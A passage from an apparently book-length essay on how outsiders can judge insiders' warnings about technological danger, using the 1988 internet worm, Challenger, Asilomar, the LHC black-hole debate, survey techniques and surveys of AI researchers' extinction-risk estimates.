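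Spafford also observes that specialists had already written about the weaknesses of Unix, but that the scale of the break-ins surprised almost everyone. The specialists knew about the individual flaws but had not imagined somebody using them to break into thousands of computers in one night. This matters for judging silence, because an outsider who had interviewed these experts in October 1988 might have learned about every flaw and still not heard a forecast of the worm.

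### Nobody's job

The people who ran the early network had priorities other than security. ARPA existed to support new research rather than to run a finished service, and it left security to the universities and agencies that owned the computers. GAO found that many of their system managers were researchers who did the job part-time, and that some lacked the skills for it. An ARPA official defended the arrangement, saying that decentralisation had given the internet the flexibility to grow. The number of computers listed in a network database rose from about 200 in 1982 to more than 60,000 by early 1989.

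Responsibility for individual flaws was just as scattered. Berkeley's programmers relied on the starting numbers to keep forgers out, but the protocol's designers had never promised that the numbers would be hard to guess. Either group could reasonably see the problem as the other's. While the worm was spreading, many users did not know whom to tell. More than a month later, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied repairs for the two bugs. One large manufacturer explained that a single repair could require about 12 versions for its different machines.

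When nobody is responsible for a danger, adding more insiders may not produce more warnings. Suppose one engineer is responsible for a flaw and has a 90% chance of reporting it. Now suppose that 100 engineers know about it, but each assumes that somebody else has dealt with it and has only a 1% chance of reporting it. All 100 would stay silent about a real flaw 37% of the time, compared with 10% for the one responsible engineer.

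Users also valued convenience. Lists of trusted machines had often let intruders in before 1988, but users liked not having to type a password for every computer. Better security would have inconvenienced them immediately, while much of the harm from its absence fell on people who joined the network years later and had no say in its design. Ware had expected owners to protect themselves only against threats they could see, and few threats were visible in a small network of researchers who mostly trusted one another.

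### Thirty minutes

On 19 May 1998, seven hackers from a Boston group called L0pht testified to the US Senate, using names such as Mudge and Space Rogue. The hearing record, *Weak Computer Security in Government* (Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, 1998), highlights in its summary their claim that within 30 minutes they could make the entire internet unusable for a couple of days. They said that they had told the appropriate authorities how this could be done, and that nobody had fixed the problem.

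This warning reached outsiders. CBS News reported that Senator John Glenn said attacks on computers were in some ways "a whole new way of making warfare". It also reported that internet security experts thought some of the group's claims might be exaggerated. The senators could not test the 30-minute claim themselves.

The hackers' explanation for the poor state of security was easier to assess. Software companies were not liable for insecure products, so failure cost them nothing, as Benton's *A disaster foretold* summarises the testimony. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, also blamed the lack of liability, and their agreement is more informative because he and the hackers came from very different backgrounds. Anyone could check the law on liability and see that people kept buying the products.

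In *Computer-Related Infrastructure Risks for Federal Agencies*, Neumann (1998) reminded the senators that he had given similar evidence to their investigations subcommittee in June 1996. Two decades after the L0pht hearing, the National Security Archive (2019) judged that the response of government and industry had often been incomplete. By 1998, then, the lack of action was no longer due to a lack of public warnings.

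### What the designers say now

*A Flaw In The Design* (Timberg, 2015) recounts that David Clark, an MIT scientist who helped design the internet, was chairing a meeting of network engineers when he heard about a dangerous worm. Clark denies that the designers had overlooked security. They knew there were untrustworthy people, he told Timberg, "and we thought we could exclude them" (quoted in Bibliobytes, *Internet of Crime?*, 2015). They expected the internet to be what Ware calls a closed environment, but it turned out to be an open one.

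Vint Cerf, who designed the internet's core protocols with Robert Kahn, says that stopping to add public-key cryptography, a way for strangers to exchange secret messages, would have delayed the project. He had already been working on it for five years and wanted to see whether it worked. He also thinks that security can be added later. KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, a blog post by a company that sells security training, quotes and disputes these remarks. It points out that in 1978 the National Security Agency resisted encrypting the internet's protocols, so haste may not have been the only obstacle.

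Some forms of stronger security were more feasible than others. Researchers first published public-key cryptography in 1976, and encrypting everything would have taken a lot of processing time on the computers of the day. Refusing to treat a sender's address as proof of identity needed no new mathematics. By 1989, Bellovin had also proposed a fix for the starting numbers. Generating them with a standard encryption method took only about 2.3 milliseconds per connection on a slow machine.

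Cerf was partly right that security could be added later, since most web traffic is now encrypted. But Bellovin found that flaws in a protocol are very hard to repair once millions of machines depend on it, and his improved 1996 remedy spread less widely than he had hoped. Both men were explaining their own decisions many years later, so the memos of the 1970s and 1980s are better evidence of what insiders thought at the time.

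### Geer's dismissal

Criticising the security of a product became riskier once large companies depended on selling it. Dan Geer had helped capture copies of the worm at MIT in 1988. By 2003 he was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy that had absorbed the L0pht group and had Microsoft as a client. That September he and six other specialists published a report arguing that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger, because a single flaw in Windows could expose most of the world's computers at once. The worm had shown this on a small scale, since it could run only on two makes of computer with Berkeley Unix.

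@stake dismissed Geer when the report came out. The company said it had not approved the report and did not share its opinions, and Microsoft said it had played no part in the decision. A trade group that included Microsoft's competitors had published the report, so @stake could have objected for ordinary business reasons, and one dismissal can't establish a trend. But Metcalfe's 1973 memo, unlike Geer's report, had not threatened an important customer, and other consultants could see what had happened to Geer. An outsider should therefore have read less into security consultants' silence about Microsoft in 2004 than into engineers' silence about the Arpanet thirty years earlier.

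### Search before counting

Suppose a network is 50% likely to have a serious flaw. If it does, there is a 90% chance that the technical literature describes it and a 10% chance that a newspaper does. If it doesn't, the chance of a mistaken warning is 20% in the technical literature and 2% in a newspaper.

| What the outsider finds | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
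| Nothing in the newspapers | 0.92 | 48% |
| Nothing in the technical literature | 0.13 | 11% |
| A warning in the technical literature | 4.5 | 82% |

An outsider learns very little from newspapers alone, and much more from searching conference papers, engineers' memos and testimony, whether or not the search turns up warnings. An outsider who can't follow the papers can ask a librarian or a specialist in a neighbouring field for the best-known criticisms of the technology, and then ask whose job it was to act on them.

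The warnings that mattered are easier to pick out in hindsight than they were at the time. Ware, Metcalfe and Bellovin are famous partly because they were right, but the large security literature also contains warnings about flaws that never mattered. The more common those are, the less an outsider learns from finding a warning. A warning is more useful if it explains exactly how an attack would work, as Morris's did, because other specialists can then try the attack.

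### Insecure and successful

The people who warned that the network was insecure were right, but it still became one of the most useful inventions of the century. The L0pht group warned that the whole network could be made unusable for days, and nobody has done this. Evidence that attackers can break into a network's computers may hardly bear on whether break-ins will do so much harm that the network should not be built.

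Suppose an outsider in 1989 thought the network was 50% likely to be seriously insecure and that, if it was, there was a 10% chance of disaster, making the overall probability of disaster 5%. Reading Bellovin's paper might have raised the probability of serious insecurity to 95%, but the probability of disaster only to 9.5%. Many insiders who knew about the flaws and kept using the network probably reasoned this way, so their lack of alarm about a disaster did not show that they had missed the flaws.

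To judge the second claim, the outsider needed to know what attackers stood to gain, how much damage they could do and how quickly defenders could repair it. The worm provided some evidence. Volunteers had removed it from most sites within two days, and it had destroyed no files. But experts told GAO that with a few changes it could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks. So the damage was limited partly because Morris had not written the worm to do more.

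## Weigh the insiders who do speak, including those who were wrong

Alice Hamilton was right about leaded gasoline, Victor DeNoble was right about nicotine, and Bob Metcalfe was right about passwords. These cases alone can't show that insiders who break with colleagues are usually right, because other insiders have made some sacrifice to give sincere warnings about dangers that turned out to be small. An outsider who hears a warning today has to weigh it without knowing which kind it is.

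### What one dissenter shows

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had inspected rubber seals from earlier flights and found the worst signs of leaking gas after the coldest launch, and the forecast for the next morning was even colder. NASA officials objected to the advice, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

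Few warnings from insiders are as good as this one. The engineers had examined the seals themselves. They named a part, a cause and a date, so other people could check their reasoning and events could prove them wrong. Several of them agreed, and none stood to gain from annoying the company's most important customer. But *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares their warning with warnings about AI, points out that they had no large trials from which to calculate a probability. NASA had to decide with only rough expert judgement to go on.

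A dissenter's potential gain matters because it changes how often people give false warnings. Suppose an insider with nothing to gain has a 20% chance of warning the public about a real danger and a 2% chance of warning about an imaginary one. A warning multiplies the odds of danger by 10. If a book contract raises those chances to 30% and 10%, a warning multiplies the odds by only 3. It is still evidence, and an outsider can discount it without assuming that the insider is lying.

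Colleagues provide the strongest evidence when they can confirm what the dissenter saw. If an engineer reports that a product failed a test, the word of one colleague who saw the test is stronger evidence than the support of fifty who trust her. Nobody can confirm a warning that "this could end badly" in the same way, and no later event can refute it.

### What it costs to speak

A costly signal is an act that would require too great a sacrifice from most people who did not hold the belief it expresses. Insiders can show concern in several ways, and some require much greater sacrifices than others.

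| Act | What it costs | Who might do it without being very worried |
|---|---|---|
| Resigning | A salary and a position, but little for someone with another offer | People who were leaving anyway or had quarrelled with a manager |
| Forfeiting pay or equity | The sum itself | Very few people, unless they are already rich |
| Signing a letter by name | Some risk to a career, which shrinks as the list grows | People who don't want to refuse their colleagues |
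| Posting anonymously | Almost nothing, unless someone identifies the author | Anyone, including rivals and hoaxers |

Suppose that 1 in 50 insiders who believed a risk claim would give up a million dollars to say so, compared with 1 in 5,000 of those who did not. Giving up the money then multiplies the odds that a speaker is sincere by 100. It raises the odds that the claim is true by much less, since a sincere insider can be mistaken. If insiders judge slightly better than a coin toss, as in the earlier example, even being certain that one of them believes the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by only 1.5.

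An anonymous post is weak evidence that its author is sincere, but that doesn't matter if it contains something others can check. An outsider who can verify a leaked test result doesn't need to know what the leaker sacrificed to share it.

Resignations are hard to interpret because leaving can be in the insider's own interest. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) examined 7,154 departures of directors who sat on a company's board but didn't work for the firm. It used a statistical model to separate predictable departures, such as retirements, from surprises. After a surprise departure, the firm was about 25% more likely than average to have to correct its accounts because of irregularities, and about 24% more likely to face a lawsuit alleging fraud. Predictable departures had no such link with later trouble.

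Losing a director unexpectedly might itself have harmed the firms, so the economists also looked at firms whose directors had died. Those firms did no worse afterward. The directors who left had therefore probably seen trouble coming and wanted to protect their reputations.

In an average year only 1.57% of firms had to make such a correction, and a surprise departure raised that to about 2%, multiplying the odds by roughly 1.3. Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite research finding that directors generally don't give their true reasons for leaving. An unexplained resignation is therefore weak evidence of trouble, and even weaker evidence of any particular trouble.

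### Counting resignations

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, and an outsider counts how many resign in a year and publicly warn that its technology is dangerous. If the claim is false, the average is 5 a year, because people sometimes worry about nothing. If it is true, the average is 15. A news story about one such resignation is almost no evidence for the claim, because the chance of at least one is 99.3% if the claim is false and nearly 100% if it is true.

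The full count for the year is much more informative. If people decide independently, the number of resignations follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The likelihood ratio for *k* resignations is then

(15/5)^k × e^−(15 − 5) = 3^k / 22,026

Each resignation multiplies the odds by 3, and the passing of the year divides them by 22,026. Twelve resignations therefore favour the claim by about 24 to 1, while five count against it by about 90 to 1. It takes at least ten to favour the claim. On these assumptions, five people giving up their jobs to warn the public should reassure readers, although it would probably alarm most of them.

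But nobody knows these averages precisely. Suppose the outsider thinks each average is equally likely to be half the stated value, the stated value, or twice that value. The average would then be 2.5, 5 or 10 if the claim is false, and 7.5, 15 or 30 if it is true. To find the likelihood ratio, the outsider now averages the probability of the observed count over each set of three values and compares the two results.

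| Warning resignations in the year | If the averages are known | If each could be half or double |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 to 1 against | 2.5 to 1 against |
| 9 | 1.1 to 1 against | 1.1 to 1 against |
| 12 | 24 to 1 in favour | 1.2 to 1 in favour |
| 20 | 158,000 to 1 in favour | 30 to 1 in favour |

An outsider might initially think there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous. Twelve resignations would raise that to 86% if the outsider knew how many to expect on average with and without a real danger, but only to 23% if the outsider was unsure of those averages, even if they were sure that a real danger would triple the number. This is because the twelve resignations could come from a company where people rarely quit in protest and the technology is dangerous, or from one where they often do and the technology is safe.

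The best remedy is to count warning resignations in earlier years or at similar companies, to find out how many are normal. If staff copy one another, the twelve resignations may also represent only a few separate decisions. The calculation also assumes that insiders can tell whether the claim is true. Sometimes they can't, as when the chemists at DuPont couldn't tell what a little lead would do to children. In that case the average number of resignations is the same whether the claim is true or false, so the count isn't evidence either way.

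### Correcting for famous disasters

Books about ignored warnings usually begin with a disaster and look back for someone who predicted it. Hansen and Tickner observe in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's reports on early warnings are of this kind. Such cases can show how often somebody warned of a real disaster but not how often somebody warned of one that never came, and an outsider needs both figures.

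Suppose 20 of 1,000 technologies cause disasters, and insiders warn about 18 of those 20 but also about 98 of the 980 harmless ones. A historian who studied only the disasters would find that insiders had warned about 90% of them. But of the 116 technologies that drew a warning, only 18, or 16%, led to disaster. A warning is still useful because it raises the probability of disaster from 2% to 16%, but disaster remains much less likely than not.

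One way to avoid this problem is to choose the cases before looking at how they ended. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University did roughly this. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 from a list by an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, and used what was learned in later decades to judge which alarms had been justified. The cases included asbestos and thalidomide, which did terrible harm, and the flavouring MSG, which most scientists now consider safe in ordinary amounts. Mazur found that warnings from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from officials or citizen campaigners. That supports giving insiders extra weight, though 31 cases is a small sample, and a list of public controversies leaves out warnings the public never heard.

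### The biologists who halted their own experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists feared that the bacteria might escape the laboratory, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer-causing genes. Berg discussed the hazards with about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily that year, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes his memory of them sitting up until about midnight over beer. He put off the experiment.

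Berg also asked Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and was surprised that Crick had no comment. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, attributes Crick's silence to several causes, including his psychological state at the time and his reluctance to pursue social or political questions when challenged, so the silence was not evidence about the danger.

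In 1973 biologists at a conference on nucleic acids decided to make their concerns public, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. Berg and other leading researchers published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974 asking colleagues everywhere to halt two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and joining the genes of animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* adds that they advised caution with other animal DNA, because much of it contains sequences also found in tumour viruses.

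This was a strong warning by the tests above. The signatories were among the people who knew the experiments best, and they named the ones that worried them. They included James Watson, who discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had just developed a practical way to clone genes. They were delaying work in their own field at a very exciting time, and acting against their own interests made their warning more credible.

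In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar on the California coast. They agreed to resume most of the work under restrictions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, and to postpone the most dangerous experiments. Some experiments would need sealed laboratories, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded.

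Researchers then found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. When they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, the bacteria hardly ever infected the animals, although the virus itself infected them easily. Biologists also discovered in 1977 that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so bacteria seldom make working proteins from those genes. The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of the decade, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special precautions.

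Some who had raised the alarm changed their minds. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, had wanted an even broader halt in 1974. He then spent years developing a weakened strain and told the NIH in 1977 that his results had convinced him even the ordinary laboratory strain was not dangerous. Watson came to regard the 1974 letter as a mistake and campaigned against the rules, which he thought wasted time and money on a danger that no evidence had ever supported.

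Curtiss's retraction is the better evidence. He gave up a position he had defended in public, and he could point to experiments that others could repeat. Watson may have been just as sincere, but he ran a laboratory that the rules restricted, so he had something to gain from changing his mind.

Berg continued to defend the caution, and there is a good case for it. The signatories of 1974 had said that nobody knew whether the experiments would cause an epidemic, and that it was worth finding out first. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a disaster 1,000 times as bad as a year's delay. The expected loss from going ahead would then equal 20 years' delay, so a pause of a year or two would be worthwhile even though it would probably prove unnecessary. We can't conclude from one harmless outcome that a 2% estimate was too high.

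The caution did have drawbacks. It frightened the public, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months. The biologists may also have been cautious about too few risks. Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not at Asilomar, and thinks he would have added to the discussion of deliberate misuse.

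### Physicists and the end of the world

In 2008 the European laboratory CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, a ring near Geneva that would smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that a collision could create a microscopic black hole, which would stay inside the Earth and eventually swallow it. The insiders in this case were particle physicists, and according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, none of them publicly suggested that the collider might be unsafe. The best-known critics were an astrophysicist, a chaos theorist and a mathematician.

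Outsiders had good reasons not to rely on a head count of physicists. Particle physicists feared for their field because the US Congress had cancelled a larger collider in 1993 after spending $2 billion on it, and some of them blamed the cancellation on disunity among physicists. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 safety report worked at CERN. The theoretical physicist Francesco Calogero had complained in 2000 that most of the colleagues with whom he had discussed an earlier American collider seemed more concerned with public relations than with objectivity.

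Earlier reassurances had not lasted either. In 1999 a panel of physicists called an accelerator that could make dangerous black holes "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, theorists calculated that the new collider might make a black hole every second if space had hidden extra dimensions. CERN's next safety study, in 2003, relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that such black holes would evaporate at once. Nobody had observed this evaporation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish the theory, wrote with a colleague that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes evaporate.

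### An argument that outsiders could check

Physicists also had an argument that did not depend on Hawking. Cosmic rays are particles from space that constantly hit the atmosphere, some of them with far more energy than any machine can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, set out the numbers:

1. About 250,000 cosmic rays hit the Earth every second with at least as much collision energy as the collider would have.
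2. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so it has been through more than 3 × 10^22 such collisions.
3. The collider's two main detectors would see about 2 × 10^17 collisions in total.
4. Nature has therefore run the whole experiment on Earth more than 100,000 times, and the Earth is still here.

Anyone can check the multiplication, and the measurements come from decades of work by cosmic-ray researchers. But the argument is weaker for black holes with no electric charge. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving at enormous speed. A charged black hole would still stop inside the Earth, but a neutral one would pass straight through. The collider's beams meet head-on, so their products can be slow enough to stay in the Earth. The Earth's survival therefore doesn't show that a slow, neutral black hole from the collider would be harmless.

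Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, addressed this by assuming that Hawking was wrong and that the black holes were stable and neutral. The growth rate of such a black hole depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow too slowly to destroy the Earth before the Sun dies. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars dense enough to stop them, but astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance.

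CERN's committees then described the result more strongly than Giddings and Mangano, who had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* credited the work with "excluding any possibility" of danger.

### What if the argument is wrong?

That stronger wording overlooks a problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety argument gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. The full probability is

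P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the full probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

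Such mistakes happen. One estimate for the earlier American collider put the risk from another kind of dangerous particle below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, which dwarfs the estimate. In 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. People can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. (White dwarfs largely avoid this problem, because astronomers would still be here to notice if they were missing.)

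For the new collider, Ord and colleagues supposed society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of a disaster that killed everyone had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. To stay under that limit, even if there was only a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure, and that the safety report should not be the final word.

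The risk then depends on how likely a disaster is if the argument fails, and the physicists had further reasons to think it unlikely, which the bare formula leaves out. A disaster would still require extra dimensions of a peculiar kind. Black holes would also have to fail to evaporate, yet lose their electric charge through a process that relies on physics very similar to that of evaporation. If these conditions together had a one in a million chance, the expected deaths in the example would fall to 0.65. Ord and colleagues praised this use of several arguments. But the arguments are not independent, since a deep enough error about gravity could undermine several at once.

 

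The objection does rule out extreme confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at an Oxford conference. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small as the overall chance of disaster.

Some readers worried that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to do that, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. The collider was different because physicists themselves had proposed theories in which it would make black holes.

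### Why this calm deserved more trust

Like the makers of leaded gasoline and cigarettes, the physicists had an interest in reassuring people. But they relied on measurements of cosmic rays and white dwarfs made by astronomers with no stake in the collider, whereas Robert Kehoe relied mostly on data from his own laboratory. The physicists could also draw on the effects of billions of years of cosmic rays striking stars, while leaded gasoline had been on sale for only 27 months when health officials judged it.

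Giddings and Mangano also disclosed in print a weakness in their own side's best-known argument before fixing it, while Philip Morris made DeNoble withdraw his paper. Tobacco executives could grow rich while their customers died, but the physicists at CERN would have died with everyone else if the world had ended. This makes a knowing lie very unlikely, though it doesn't rule out wishful thinking.

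The LHC's defenders answered their critics unevenly. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* cites two gravity specialists who found that the chaos theorist Otto Rössler had misunderstood general relativity. Giddings and Mangano replied to the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga within 19 days, but *The Black Hole Case* notes that they ignored his separate argument that very small black holes might pass through white dwarfs. An outsider should have counted that omission against them and given it more weight than the list of Nobel laureates on CERN's website.

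One of the reassurances was wrong. In August 2008 John Ellis, who co-wrote the safety report, told CERN staff that within weeks of the collider's start everyone would know the report had been right. But in one of the scenarios Giddings and Mangano had examined, a black hole would need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth, so a few quiet weeks were almost equally likely whether or not a black hole was growing inside the Earth.

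## Ask insiders in confidence: surveys of AI researchers

In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 AI researchers to invite them to take a survey on "the future of AI progress". The email did not mention danger, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey. Of the 2,778 people who replied, 58% saw at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction given as an example. Most of them had probably never said so in public, so an outsider who counted only people who publicly endorsed such warnings would have missed them.

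When an outsider can ask insiders directly, their willingness to speak in public matters much less. The evidence then depends on whether they reply, answer honestly, and know the answer.

### Ways to protect an answer

The simplest protection is to keep names off the answers, which takes little effort but can fail. If a company asks 1,000 staff for their team (20 options), grade (5) and country (4), there are 400 possible combinations, with an average of 2.5 people in each. A curious manager could identify many of them.

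Randomised response protects people even from whoever runs the survey. Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 staff at an AI company whether they have seen a safety problem that the company is hiding. Each person first flips a coin in private. On heads they say yes whatever the truth is, and on tails they answer honestly. A yes from any one person may mean only that the coin came up heads, but the firm can still work out the total. About 500 people get heads and say yes. If 600 people say yes altogether, the other 100 come from the 500 or so who got tails, so about 20% of the staff have seen such a problem. In general,

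true share = 2 × (share who say yes) − 1

Stanley Warner published the original version, which used a spinner, in 1965. The main drawback is lower precision. Honest answers to a direct question would give a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, but with the coin it is about 6 points, and the firm would need six times as many people to get the same precision. The protection is also incomplete, since a yes raises the chance that a person has seen a problem from 20% to 33%. The method relies on people following the instructions. If one in ten of those who get heads but have seen nothing are unwilling to accuse their employer by saying yes, the yeses drop to 560 and the estimate falls from 20% to 12%.

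In a list experiment, the firm instead splits the staff at random into two groups of 500. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and reports only how many are true of them. The other group sees the same four plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.3, about 20% of the staff agree with the sensitive statement. This method is easier to follow than the coin but even less precise. If the standard deviation of the answers is 1, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Anyone who reports a count of five also reveals that they agree with the sensitive statement.

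Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he published in 2004, deals with people who answer carelessly or say what they would like others to believe. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. They then earn a bonus that depends on how common their answer is compared with what people predicted:

score = ln(share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

If 30% of staff say they are worried and the geometric mean of the predictions was 20%, "worried" scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41. An answer less common than predicted gets a negative score. Accurate predictions earn a further bonus.

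This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sample of what others think. A worried engineer might guess that 30% of colleagues are worried, while an unworried one guesses 15%. The worried engineer therefore expects the average prediction to be too low, so answering "worried" should earn the bonus. By the same reasoning, the unworried engineer does best by answering "not worried". But this works only if the other respondents are honest too and everyone trusts an unfamiliar formula. It also doesn't hide anyone's answer, so someone who fears for their job will forgo the bonus.

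The surveys of AI researchers described below asked their questions directly, without coins, lists or scores. That is probably good enough for asking a professor about the distant future, but it would be less adequate for asking an engineer whether their own employer is reckless.

### What 2,778 researchers said about extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2023 survey emailed to people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of them took part. Each person received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

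| Cause named in the question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. People usually quote the median, but if an outsider had to trust one of these researchers, picked at random, the expected value of that researcher's estimate would be the mean.

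About 68% of respondents thought a good outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad one at least a 5% chance. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

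These answers are now three years old, and they describe how researchers felt in the year that GPT-4 came out.

### What worries them most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked an even larger group to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and they analysed 4,260 replies. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who worked on the survey, takes the results to suggest that they are not.

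I don't think the 3% can support that, and neither does simple arithmetic.

A researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely and large-scale fraud is almost certain may well name fraud rather than extinction. If every researcher thought this way, nobody would name extinction in the London survey, but the median answer to the 2023 question would still be 5%. The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the replies. They separately counted worries about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%). Adding these would raise the figure to at most 12%, still a small minority.

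The survey is better evidence about how researchers weigh AI's risks against its benefits. About 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe. They argue that such a question treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that a single number hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They add that the question leaves no room for people who would describe the danger differently. AI Impacts replies that every policy relies on some guess about the future. It also says people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true.

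Each side has a point, because they want the answers for different purposes. Counting how many insiders give a probability above 0% is enough to show whether they dismiss a risk claim. But an outsider who wants to adopt their 5% as the actual probability needs evidence that they are good at forecasting.

### Who didn't reply

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. One of them was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many were asked from a doomer's perspective. If most people who shared his opinion also declined, the results would make the field look more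 worried than it is.

AI Impacts has some good evidence against a large bias of this kind. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else, and they are unlikely to have joined to raise an alarm. The evidence is weaker for the other large survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started, and they analysed replies from only about 4% of the people they emailed.

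An outsider can also calculate how much non-response could matter by replacing speaking rates with response rates in the speaking-rate formula. The table shows this calculation for the 58% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, labelled "concerned".

| Who was more likely to reply | Share of all contacted researchers who were concerned |
|---|---|
| The concerned, by five times | 22% |
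| The concerned, by two times | 41% |
| Neither | 58% |
| The unconcerned, by two times | 73% |
| The unconcerned, by five times | 87% |

A factor of five is hard to believe when the invitation didn't mention risk, but quite plausible when people know the subject in advance, as an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 showed. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the talk. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar was about 50% before the talk, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023.

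Self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap. Respondents to the Harvard question had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. They chose from ranges instead of writing in their own answers, and AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime. Few in the audience were AI researchers.

Another question allows a cleaner comparison because other pollsters had used exactly the same wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 national poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience was far from representative of Harvard opinion, and Kestin and Soares say plainly that it was self-selected.

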